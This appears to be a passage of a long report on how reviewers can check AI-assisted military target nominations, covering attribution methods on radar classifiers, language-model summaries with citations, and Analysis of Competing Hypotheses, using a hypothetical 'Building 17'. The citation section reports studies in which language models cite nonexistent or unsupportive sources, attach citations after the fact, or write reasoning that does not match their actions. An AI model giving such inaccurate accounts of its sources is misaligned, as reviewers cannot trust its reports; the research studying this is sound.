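Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on an explanation's purpose, using the notices US lenders send to rejected applicants as an example. A target reviewer usually wants to know whether the nomination would survive the loss of some evidence. Comprehensiveness is the closer measure for this, but the test should remove all the reports from one source together.

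### Radar images of vehicles

Most of these experiments used everyday photographs. Synthetic aperture radar, which can image the ground at night and through cloud, is closer to military practice. Researchers have known for two decades that radar image classifiers can rely on cues other than the target. The standard test set, MSTAR, has images of ten types of military vehicle, and neural networks classify about 99% of them correctly.

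Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the center of each image in both training and testing, leaving only a thin frame of background. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer set with 40 types of civilian vehicle, it reached 63.3% without the vehicle, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

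Images of one vehicle share a background unrelated to the vehicle, and the network learns it, which lowers accuracy in new places. When Shaya trained on two simple scenes and tested on three cluttered ones, accuracy was 22.8% with the whole image and 30.8% with only the vehicle visible. Another network, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more, although its ordinary accuracy was nearly the same.

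Earlier studies had found signs of this using attribution methods. Shaya describes two of them. In one, GradCAM showed that a network with 97.6% accuracy relied on background for six of the ten vehicle types. The other used Shapley values to measure the contributions of vehicle, shadow and background. These studies are probably the best evidence that attribution methods can expose a real fault in a military classifier. But analysts had to look at whole classes of image to find the pattern, and a reviewer with one heat map for one building has much less evidence.

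The same literature shows that deleting an input from a trained network and retraining without it can give different impressions of how much the input matters. In one study that Shaya cites, a trained network's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when researchers removed the background. Shaya trained a network on vehicles alone, and it reached 98.5%. A network can therefore work without the background, but one that has learned to use it may depend on it heavily. Tests on one version of a classifier don't establish how another version works.

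Heat maps can understate the importance of radar shadows. A shadow alone can identify a vehicle fairly well. In another study that Shaya describes, a network given only shadows scored 77.0%. But Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline, so with a black baseline, a fully black pixel gets zero importance even if the network relies on it.

None of these breakdowns measures whether the score is right. The values in a Shapley chart would add up just as exactly in the cluttered scenes, where the classifier was wrong more than three times out of four.

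### When the methods disagree

Attribution methods often disagree, so a reviewer may not be able to check one against another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanations of the same prediction conflict. They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite order for multiple cases. Disagreement was worse for text, where there are more inputs. For images, agreement depended on the size of the region being scored. LIME and SHAP agreed closely about large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 for individual pixels.

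Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these tools and asked which explanation they would trust. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know how to choose.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a 2026 study of credit risk, found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ordered them differently. SHAP ranked LIME's top input eleventh. If this is typical, a reviewer could use the top ten as a list of inputs to check but shouldn't rely on which one comes first.

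*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that the explanation methods agree. This would spare the reviewer some confusion, but agreement between methods that developers have pushed toward each other isn't proof of accuracy. The agreement between E2 and E3 has a somewhat similar limitation.

Sarpong and Commey are less troubled when methods disagree. They argue that each method makes different assumptions, so asking which one is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers. That is a fair description of the methods, but it means the reviewer has to know which question matters before opening the chart.

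### The impossibility theorem

For some questions, none of the popular methods will help. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) considered methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the score and the baseline, as in the example with imagery and phone data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the value it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

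The user in the theorem wants to know how the model behaves near the case at hand, for example whether more militia-linked phone calls would raise or lower the score. The user sees only the attribution and must choose between two possible behaviors, A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the guaranteed chance of recognizing A plus the guaranteed chance of recognizing B can't exceed 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

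The proof constructs two models that get the same attribution but behave in opposite ways. Suppose phone data gets an attribution of 0.30 in both, compared with an average building. In one model, the score is still rising at Building 17's level of phone traffic, so another call would increase it. In the other, the score peaked at slightly less traffic, so another call would reduce it. The attribution reflects the whole change from the average building to Building 17, so it doesn't show how the score would respond to one more call.

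The theorem assumes that the model could be any of a rich set of functions, which is true of ordinary neural networks, and that the baseline includes cases far from the one in question. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prove that SHAP is usually wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing when used to judge whether raising an input would raise the score, or whether the model was sensitive to an input at all. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

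*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers a partial solution. It shows that attributing a score to individual inputs can fail even for very simple functions if some inputs correlate, but attributing it to groups of inputs can succeed. This is another reason to show E2 and E3 as one entry.

### Interpretable models and direct tests

One response to these problems is to use a model that needs no separate explanation, such as the likelihood-ratio calculation, where the weights in the breakdown are the numbers that produced the score. Researchers are trying to build neural networks with the same property. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) describes a radar recognition network meant to be accurate and transparent in its reasoning. It criticizes earlier designs that made the inputs understandable but not the features the network computed from them.

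Such models make explanations faithful but don't correct bad evidence. The 98% breakdown for Building 17 was perfectly faithful, but it counted one person twice. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) similarly points out that an image model can use its own explanation to produce a prediction even when that explanation gives random-looking importance to the pixels. The paper therefore also requires an explanation to detect relevant signals, stay stable when the context changes and be enough to recover the prediction.

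Another reply is to test a causal question directly. Sarpong and Commey explain that a causal effect is the change in the prediction when someone intervenes on an input, while most attribution methods compute associations with some reference data. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with changed inputs. For a reviewer, the most useful change is often removing a source.

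With the invented ratios, removing either E2 or E3 alone from the original calculation lowers the odds from 48 to 1 to 12 to 1. Removing the human source removes both reports and lowers the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. If the reviewer also rejects the nine-year-old entry, the odds fall to 0.6 to 1, or 38%, and Building 17 is more likely to be something other than a militia store. These results are easier to act on than a bar chart because each one corresponds to a question the reviewer might ask.

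To remove a source, the software needs a lineage graph that traces the reports back to it. Unless developers trained a neural network on incomplete cases, its score may fall only because it handles missing inputs badly, as with the pictures full of holes. A rerun also shows only what the model depends on, not what the militia does. The phone data may be true and important even if the score hardly changes without it.

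Investigators could run the same tests after a strike if they had the exact version of the model, the inputs as they were at the time, and the baseline used for any chart the reviewer saw.

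## Source citations in summaries written by language models

Targeting software can also present the case for Building 17 as a few paragraphs written by a language model, with a citation after each sentence. A reviewer can check a citation more easily than an attribution chart, because they can look up the cited report. But the report may not exist, may not support the sentence, or may not have influenced what the model wrote.

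### Language models in Maven

In November 2024, Palantir announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's language model Claude to classified networks. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the tools Palantir offers Maven users for working with such models. One lets users analyze documents they have uploaded, and another provides assistants that can draw on an organization's own information. A former Maven technology chief described models that take in thousands of detections from image-recognition programs and look for patterns over time.

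Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets in the 2026 war with Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude didn't directly create targets but worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that simplifies the operator's work and doesn't itself recommend targets. But The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Klare (2026) also writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to generate and rank target lists.

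These accounts may be compatible. If a commander asks for a list of missile batteries in order of importance, a language model could interpret the request while other parts of Maven find and rank the sites. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organization, notes that the details of Claude's use are not public.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that Claude had no connection to weapons. Claude summarized information, so the quality of its summaries matters even if it never proposed a target.

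The Pentagon has since replaced Claude. Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reported the court's decision in September. That month, the Pentagon's technology chief said that Maven had switched "months ago" and that its users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's technology chief said the change had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

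Kahn was more worried about the users. They learn which mistakes a model tends to make, and after a switch they may keep checking for those mistakes while the new model makes different ones.

### How a cited summary is made

Software usually produces a cited summary in three steps:

1. **Retrieval.** A search program picks out passages that seem relevant to the request.
2. **Drafting.** The language model writes text based on those passages, its instructions and what it learned in training.
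3. **Attachment.** The model adds citations as it writes, or a separate process adds them afterward.

Each step can introduce errors. Retrieval systems often cut documents into short passages, so the model may receive the sentence in E4 that places a device at Building 17 but not the next one, which explains that the position is an estimate. When drafting, the model mixes the passages with its memory. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that a model may answer from memory and then append a plausible, or even correct, citation to a source that played no part in the answer.

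### Sources that don't exist

Early language models were notorious for inventing references. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 in which error rates fell from over 70% to under 50% as the models improved.

Models that can search the web do much better. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten models and agents cited in answers to research questions. They counted an address as invented if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy of it. The share of invented addresses ranged from 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in "deep research" mode, in which an agent runs many searches and writes a long report. Some of the addresses counted as invented may have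 been real, since the archive is incomplete.

Dead links in citations are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a small program that tests web addresses, and the share of dead links in the models' citations fell from 5–16% to below 1%. The program was less useful to a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, which ran the checks but kept proposing addresses that had failed them.

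A targeting cell can check citations more easily because its reports have identifiers in databases it can search. Ordinary software could look up every cited identifier and block any summary containing one that isn't in the databases. The lookup would confirm only that a cited report exists, not that it supports the sentence citing it.

### Sources that don't support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with citations. Software then opened every cited page, and another language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. These are some of the results:

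| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicked a few links would nearly always find a real page on the right subject and could easily conclude that the citations were sound. The wide range in the last column also supports Kahn's concern about switching models, since people used to one model's citations may trust another's too much.

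Allowing more tool calls (searches and similar steps) made the citations worse. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when combining too many sources. The test covered only two models, but it is a good reason not to treat a long list of sources for a target nomination as a sign of care.

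Under the strict scoring, a claim failed if the cited page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain, so a failed claim could still be true. A citation at the end of a passage also counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, so the judge may have failed some claims that a human reader would have passed.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) found a lower error rate for agents working on biomedical questions. Nearly all their citations existed, but 15.9% of the real ones didn't support the claim. The judge read only each cited paper's title and abstract and had a separate category for partial support, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable. *OpenBioRQ* argues that a real identifier on the wrong claim is more serious than an obvious fake, because readers are more likely to trust it.

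None of these tests used intelligence reports, and newer models may do better. A closed set of five documents should also be easier to cite correctly than the open web.

### Sources that support the claim but didn't produce it

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the statement depended on the source. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany. The model can answer from its training data, but it finds a document that confirms the answer and cites it. The citation is correct but unfaithful, because the model would have given the same answer without the document.

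Testing for this requires changing the documents and running the model again. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a model five passages and told it to end every sentence with one citation. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked the same question again. The original source was still among the passages, so a model that cited by meaning should have kept citing it.

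In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small and open. Its citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on other web text. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse. This makes sense, because the training did not reward citing the right passage.

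Another possible interpretation of the test is that, once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it is just following the instruction to answer from the passages. The rates also can't be applied to the much larger models that Maven uses. But the experiment does show that matching words can be enough to make a model cite a passage. That is a concern for E2 and E3, since a report that repeats another will contain many of the same words.

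Faithfulness matters even when the cited source supports the claim, though it may not matter much for that one claim. If the model called Building 17 a militia store because of the nine-year-old entry in E1 but cited E2, a reviewer who opened E2 would never look at the entry that the summary depends on.

### Stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and software can show this text to a reviewer or keep it for investigators. The model generates this text in the same way as any other, although it reads like a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

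Khan and Bhuyan describe a 2025 study of two of the same search agents, in which Xu and colleagues found that the agents' written reasoning didn't always match their searches, the information they retrieved or their answers. Both agents are small, so the study is more a warning about the method than a measure of current models. Khan and Bhuyan add that faithful reasoning and faithful citation are separate. An agent can describe its search accurately and still cite the wrong passage.

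An investigator should therefore rely on the software's log of an agent's actions to find out what it searched for and opened. Learning what drove the answer requires changing the inputs. If the model wrote that the signals hit (E4) was decisive, the reviewer's staff could remove it and run the request several times, because a model's answers can vary by chance. If the conclusion stayed the same each time, E4 probably wasn't decisive.

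### Checking claims automatically

Software can check a summary one claim at a time. Onweller and colleagues used this procedure for their study:

1. Split the text into sentences and match each one with its citations.
2. Fetch the text of each cited source.
3. Ask a language model whether the source supports the sentence.
4. Record a pass or a fail for each pair of sentence and source.

The first two steps need little judgment, and most of the uncertainty is in the third. On AttributionBench (2024), an older benchmark cited by Onweller and colleagues, a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored about 80% on a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. Current models are probably better, but judging models are known to favor longer answers and their own output, among other biases, so a command should use different models for writing and checking. People also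 disagree about what counts as support. A 2025 study by Seo and colleagues found that ambiguous human labels substantially changed which checkers ranked highest.

Even a fairly good checker passes some unsupported claims. Suppose a set of summaries contains 100 cited claims, 60 supported and 40 unsupported, and the checker is right 80% of the time on both kinds. It will pass 48 of the supported claims and 8 of the unsupported ones, so one in seven of the claims that pass will lack support. It will also wrongly flag 12 supported claims, which the reviewer will have to read.

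A checker that compares a sentence with its source also can't detect errors in the source, outdated information or omissions from the summary. If the model never received the photograph of families at Building 17, every sentence in its summary could still pass the check.

### A sentence about Building 17

Suppose a language model writes this sentence for the nomination:

> Two sources confirm that the militia keeps weapons in Building 17 (E2, E3).

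Both reports exist and both are about the right building. To check the sentence properly, software or a person has to break it into smaller claims:

| Claim | What the reports contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The militia keeps something in Building 17 | Both reports contain this claim | Supported |
| It keeps weapons there | Both reports mention only supplies | Not supported |
| Two sources confirm it | E2 comes from one person, and E3 doesn't name its source | Not supported |

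A checker that works on whole sentences would give one verdict each for E2 and E3. If both failed, the reviewer would know something was wrong but not necessarily what. A finer check should catch "weapons," because the word isn't in either report.

The number of sources is harder to check. Neither report alone can establish that there are two sources, and a checker might just count the citations. If an analyst changed "weapons" to "supplies," the sentence might pass even though it still presented one person's statement as two. The cell made the same error when it counted E2 and E3 separately, which inflated the odds.

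The software could also test where the sentence came from. "Weapons" might be the model's guess about what militias store, or its interpretation of "militia store" in E1. Staff could remove E1 and run the request again to see whether the word disappears. They could then restore E1 and remove E2 and E3 together. If the model still wrote that the militia keeps weapons there, E2 and E3 weren't the basis for the claim.

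None of these tests can identify the partner service's source. A lineage graph could, if it contained the link from E3 back to the person behind E2. Otherwise, the reviewer would have to read the two reports side by side, notice how similar they are and call the partner service. A reviewer with 20 targets can't do this for every citation, but could do it for the sentences essential to the nomination.

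## Testing the evidence against rival explanations of a target

Even if every sentence in a summary of Building 17 matches its source, the building may not be a militia store. A nomination collects evidence for one explanation, and much of that evidence may fit other explanations equally well. To check for this, intelligence services teach Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which an analyst uses a table to compare each piece of evidence with several explanations.

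The CIA analyst Richards Heuer proposed the method in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) to correct a common habit. Analysts pick the answer that seems most likely, look for evidence that supports it, and stop when they find enough. They can easily miss that most of this evidence would also support a different answer.

### Heuer's eight steps

The book's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, sets out this procedure:

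1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Include assumptions, and anything that ought to be visible but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and rate how consistent it is with each hypothesis.
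4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary. Delete items that don't help to tell the hypotheses apart, but keep them in a separate list.
5. Compare the hypotheses by trying to disprove them. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Find the few items that the conclusion depends on, and consider what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favorite.
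8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion.

Heuer calls an item of evidence diagnostic if it helps to tell the hypotheses apart. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have, because many illnesses cause a fever.

Step 5 follows from the same idea. An analyst can nearly always list a lot of evidence consistent with a reasonable hypothesis. Evidence that clearly conflicts with the hypothesis is harder to find, and a single item may be enough to reject the hypothesis.

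### The Building 17 matrix

Suppose a reviewer asks the targeting cell to compare three hypotheses:

- **Militia store:** the militia now uses the whole building as a store.
- **Civilian use:** civilians use the building, and the militia never has.
- **Mixed or former military use:** the militia shares the building with civilians, or it used the building once and has left.

A common version of the method rates each pair from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), with 0 for neutral. The cell might fill in the matrix like this:

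| Item | Militia store | Civilian use | Mixed or former use |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, database entry: "militia store" | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| E2, human source: militia keeps supplies there | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| E3, partner report: the same claim | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| E4, militia-linked device at or near the building | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| E5, classifier label: storage site | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The cell has taken E1 to describe the building today. E2 gets a 0 in the last column because it fits a shared building but not one the militia has left. E4 is neutral on civilian use because the device could belong to a neighbor. E5 gets the same rating in every column, so the cell would delete it at step 4.

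To score the matrix, the cell adds up only the negative ratings in each column:

| Evidence counted | Militia store | Civilian use | Mixed or former use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five items | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Without the duplicate, E3 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Without the stale entry, E1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Without E1 and E3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Removing E3 never changes the order of the hypotheses, although it shows that the case against civilian use is weaker than it looked. Removing E1, the nine-year-old entry, matters more because it was the only item with a negative rating for mixed or former use. Without it, that hypothesis is tied with a militia store. When both items are removed, the only evidence against civilian use is one person's statement.

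Instead of deleting E1, the cell could reread it as a statement about the building nine years ago, which fits a current store and a former one equally well. The top two hypotheses would remain tied, and E1 would still count against the idea that the militia was never there.

The tie matters legally. If the militia has left, the building is probably not a lawful target. If the militia shares it with civilians, an attack might be lawful, but the reviewers would have to weigh the expected harm to those civilians. The cell should therefore split the third hypothesis in two at step 4.

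### Evidence that ought to be there

The militia store has a score of 0 in every version, but the cell chose all five items because they supported the nomination. A matrix that contains only those items can't show any evidence against the nomination.

Heuer's second step offers a way out. For each hypothesis, the analyst asks what they would expect to see if it were true, and if they don't see it, why not. It may not have happened, someone may be hiding it, or nobody may have looked. The cell could add rows for these expected observations:

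| Expected observation | Militia store | Civilian use | Mixed or former use | What the cell has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent images of guards or of vehicles unloading | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Nobody searched |
| Recent images of families or customers | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Nobody searched |

A list of supporting items has no place for these rows, and a lineage graph can't include an item that nobody used. The last column of the matrix gives the reviewer something specific to request. The cell shouldn't rate either row until someone has searched, because the lack of a search isn't evidence for any hypothesis.

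Suppose someone searches the archive and finds last month's photograph of families going in and out. The cell rates it −2 for a militia store and +1 for the other two explanations. Even with E1 and E3 still in the matrix, the scores become −2, −3 and −1, and mixed or former use ranks first.

Analysts also need to be careful when a search finds nothing. Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, US intelligence had reported no indication of a test in the near term. Heuer argues that analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see any signs if India was hiding its preparations. Similarly, a lack of guards at Building 17 is weak evidence against a store if the militia makes its stores look ordinary, and a lack of civilians in the images means little if the satellite only passed over at night.

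The matrix tests only the hypotheses that someone thought to list. If the cell had listed only "militia store" and "private house," it would have had no reason to consider that the militia might have moved out.

### Experiments with the method

Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, ran an early comparison of the method with less formal approaches. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2006), he found a significant advantage for the method. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, call the same results mixed, because the method helped analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another.

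Cheikes and colleagues ran a test of their own, which Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) later published as a journal article. They gave 24 employees of a research company three possible causes of the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, along with 60 pieces of evidence in four batches. Half learned the method and filled in a matrix as they read, while the others filled one in only at the end.

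The experiment tested whether people who already believed in one cause would rate new evidence as stronger support for it, measured as a correlation where 0 would mean no such tendency. Among people with no experience of intelligence analysis, the correlation was 0.77 without the method and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without the method and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The method seemed to help novices but not the professionals it was written for, though each of the four groups had only five or seven people.

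A larger experiment tested 50 British intelligence analysts, who had about 14 months' experience on average. Trainers taught half of them the method in a half-day session and told them to use it. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. The researchers could use the same figures to calculate the right answer, which was the most likely tribe, with a probability of 46%.

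Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined how the analysts had worked:

| | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Gave two or more tribes the same rank | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
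| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. Most counted evidence for and against, which Dhami and colleagues consider the better strategy. The mismatch in the last row would be a problem for an investigator, who could find one conclusion in the nomination and a matrix in the file that supports another.

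Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, looked at the probabilities that the same 50 people gave. The average error was 0.26 with the method and 0.21 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The analysts who used the method were much better at judging which characteristics were useful. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the calculated values, compared with 0.17 for the other analysts. But this skill didn't make their final answers more accurate.

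The task used exact numbers and no doubtful sources, so it was much tidier than a target nomination. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used evidence closer to that in real reports. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, from background checks worded as "likely" or "highly likely" and informants' claims with Admiralty grades. The method gave no advantage on any of several tests of logical consistency. However, these participants weren't analysts, and the cases had no known right answer.

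Karvetski and Mandel report that in an earlier study with Irwin, people using the method tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent. The tendency grew stronger when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. So a reviewer can't assume that someone filling in the Building 17 matrix will notice that E2 and E3 share an origin. The lineage graph has to show this, and the software should then merge the two rows.

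Martha Whitesmith tested the method on an intelligence scenario in 2019. According to Karvetski and Mandel, she found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrives. The catalog description of Whitesmith's *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis* (2022) extends the criticism to the training that British and American analysts receive. Her chapter *Predicting Serial Position Effects* finds no compelling evidence that these biases work differently in intelligence than in other fields, which makes experiments on students and other volunteers somewhat more relevant to analysts.

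In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied both the hypotheses and the evidence, so the results can't show whether a matrix prompts people to look for a missing photograph, as in the Building 17 case. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) comes closer to testing this, since its participants chose which questions to ask about a suspect. Participants preferred questions that might clear the suspect whether or not they had learned the method, so there was little bias to correct. Those who had learned it also didn't apply it properly.

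*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) found only six experiments on the technique. It concludes that the method as a whole has little or no benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might be useful.

### Objections and replies

The ratings are hard to defend because the method doesn't define "consistent." Mandel and colleagues point out that an analyst could take it to mean how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, or just how well the two seem to match. In the Building 17 matrix, rating the photograph −1 instead of −2 for a militia store would tie that hypothesis with mixed or former use, and the method gives no basis for choosing between the two ratings.

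Counting only the negative ratings can also favor a poorly supported hypothesis. Mandel and colleagues compare two hypotheses across five items. The first has four ratings of +2 and one of −2. The second has one +1, three zeros and one −1. The second wins because its negative rating is smaller, although the +1 is its only support. They suspect that the rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that scientists can disprove a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but one conflicting report rarely disproves a claim about a particular building.

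A more practical objection is that the method takes a long time. The small Building 17 matrix needs 15 ratings, so a session with 20 similar targets would need 300, before anyone searched for missing evidence. Participants in the Iowa experiment took up to two hours on a single problem. Dhami and colleagues also cite a 2007 study in which army intelligence officers resisted using the method even after training and repeated instructions.

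Heuer anticipated some of this. He wrote that the matrix shouldn't dictate the conclusion, that a count of minuses gives only a rough ranking, and that practiced analysts may need the full procedure only for highly controversial issues. Later training material turned that rough ranking into a calculation. Heuer claimed that the method improves the odds of a correct answer, without guaranteeing one, and that it leaves an audit trail two people can use to find exactly where they disagree. The experiments don't support the claim of better odds.

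The audit trail is the better argument for using a matrix in targeting. If one reviewer rates E4 as neutral on civilian use and another rates it −2, they can discuss how accurately the sensor places a device instead of arguing about the whole nomination. But there is little evidence that this improves group decisions. Dhami and colleagues describe a study in which nine three-person teams shared a version of the method, and confirmation bias persisted in every team.

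A reviewer with only a few minutes might do better with a simpler technique, which is to imagine how they would have reacted to a piece of evidence if it had pointed the other way. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 study in which people told to do this became less likely to dismiss conflicting evidence.

### Replacing the ratings with probabilities

Heuer allowed analysts to put in each cell the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true. The British defense intelligence handbook has analysts judge almost the same thing, but convert their answers to scores from 0 to 4 and add them up. A Bayesian version multiplies the probabilities instead, and starts from how common each kind of building is.

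Here is such a matrix for Building 17, without E1 and E3. The numbers are invented, but on average they match the likelihood ratios that gave a 71% chance of a militia store when the only alternative was "not a militia store."

| | Militia store | Civilian use | Mixed or former use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Probability of E2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Probability of E4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
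| Probability of E5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.192 | 0.005 | 0.135 |
| Share of the total | 57.8% | 1.5% | 40.7% |

Separating the alternatives lowers the estimated chance of a militia store from 71% to 58% with no new evidence. The two-way calculation overstated the evidence for a current store because it treated the three clues as independent among all other buildings, when shared and former stores tend to produce all three together.

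E5 also regains some value. The rating of "consistent" in every column hid the fact that many civilian buildings don't look like storage sites.

The starting odds also matter. If mixed and former stores were rarer, with odds of 1 to 9 to 1, the same evidence would make a militia store 84% likely. The ordinary matrix would have the same scores in both cases because it doesn't include base rates. The Bayesian version still can't detect duplicates by itself, and someone has to estimate every number.

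Mandel and colleagues found that simple statistics can improve such estimates afterward. The British analysts' probabilities for the four tribes added up to far more than 100%. Adjusting each person's figures to total 100% and then averaging all 50 people's figures cut the error by 61%. Averaging reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount, so much of the gain from averaging didn't come from the analysts' knowledge. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it couldn't do for random numbers.

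### Matrices filled in by language models

Software can do much of this work. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a system in which an analyst writes two competing judgments and a language model fills in the matrix. The system retrieves evidence relevant to either judgment, gives each piece a row and records how it bears on both. In one scenario, an analyst compared two five-year forecasts. By reading the matrix alongside the sources, the analyst found that the answer depended on how fast the US and its allies could expand their processing and magnet manufacturing to rely less on China.

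The evaluation consisted of such scenarios and expert feedback, so it doesn't show how often the model's ratings were right or whether users reached better conclusions. For Building 17, retrieval might be the most useful part, because a search for evidence of civilian use could find the photograph that nobody in the cell had opened. The ratings would need the same checks as any other claim a model makes about a source, and a model that treated E2 and E3 as separate rows would repeat the cell's mistake.

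Models may be able to help with the first step too. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, gave 15 models 988 sets of facts from fields such as finance and accident investigation, with the conclusions removed, and asked for hypotheses worth investigating. Another model compared the answers in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above the hypotheses extracted from the experts' own documents, although only Sonnet did so in accident investigation. The comparison measured how well grounded, varied and useful the hypotheses were, not whether they were true. The effects of giving models structured analytic techniques varied by model.

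### Use in targeting

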